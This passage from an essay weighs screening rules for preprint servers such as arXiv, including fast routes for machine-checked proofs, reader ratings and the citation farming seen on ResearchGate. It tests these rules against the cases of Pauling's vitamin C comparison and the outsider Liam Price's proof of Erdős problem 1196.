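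Formal proofs give much stronger assurance, and they would help where the growth is greatest, since mathematics accounted for 62% of the increase in papers outside computer science between September 2025 and September 2026, by Contaldi's count. If arXiv required machine-checked proofs, it would keep out a lot of good mathematics that authors can't yet easily express in Lean. It could instead give papers with such proofs a faster route, so that moderators could concentrate on whether the theorem is new and correctly stated. People could exploit this by generating thousands of correct but trivial theorems that would pass any proof checker.

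### Open posting with later rating

A server could also post every paper without screening and let readers rate it afterwards. This would help outsiders whose work is sound and who only need readers to find it. But readers would do the work that moderators do now, and most would spend their time on authors they already knew. In Kuhle's model, readers ignore unknown authors when papers take little effort to write, so a good paper from a stranger might never get a first rating.

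People can also fake the ratings. *Citation Farming on ResearchGate* (2026) describes suspicious accounts on ResearchGate, a networking site for researchers. The accounts had posted several papers a month since 2022, mostly preprints with co-authors who apparently don't exist. Many of the papers were loosely connected bullet points or very short paragraphs, and some reference lists cited mainly the same few authors. Those citations would have raised the authors' papers on a site that ranked by citations. Counting only ratings from verified experts would make this kind of faking harder, but the site would then have to decide who the experts are, which brings back screening by standing.

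### A modern Pauling and a sound outsider

Suppose someone with Pauling's reputation wrote up the vitamin C comparison today with a hospital surgeon and an AI assistant. The endorsement requirement would not stop him, because the surgeon or an admirer could vouch for him. The cap would allow his single paper, he could afford any likely fee, and the paper would contain no invented references. Readers would probably rate it highly because of his name.

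Requiring data wouldn't have stopped him either. Cameron and Pauling's manuscript already included the table that reveals the problem with their starting dates. Sharing data helps critics find problems, but it doesn't make an editor act on their criticism. An AI screen might well have detected the problem, and a referee who knew clinical research should have. A journal could also have refused to publish claims about a treatment without a randomised trial. That rule would have kept the comparison out of print, but it would also have excluded useful early reports from doctors who had seen only a few patients.

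Liam Price would have had more trouble. He had no university address and no papers, so he would have needed an endorsement to post a proof of Erdős problem 1196 on arXiv by himself, however good it was. Lichtman could have endorsed him with good reason, but only after reading the proof. The cap wouldn't have affected him. A faster route for machine-checked proofs would have helped him most, once someone had confirmed that the formal statement was right.

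Outsiders in other fields can't prove sound results this way. If the accountant had asked an epidemiologist about food security and corrected her analysis, an endorser who looked only at her background would have refused both the corrected paper and the flawed one. A rule like the Frontiers journals', if it covered health surveys, would also have stopped both, since she has no patients in whom to confirm the result. Both would pass a fee, a cap, a check of references and a request for code, and telling them apart would take a nutritional epidemiologist.
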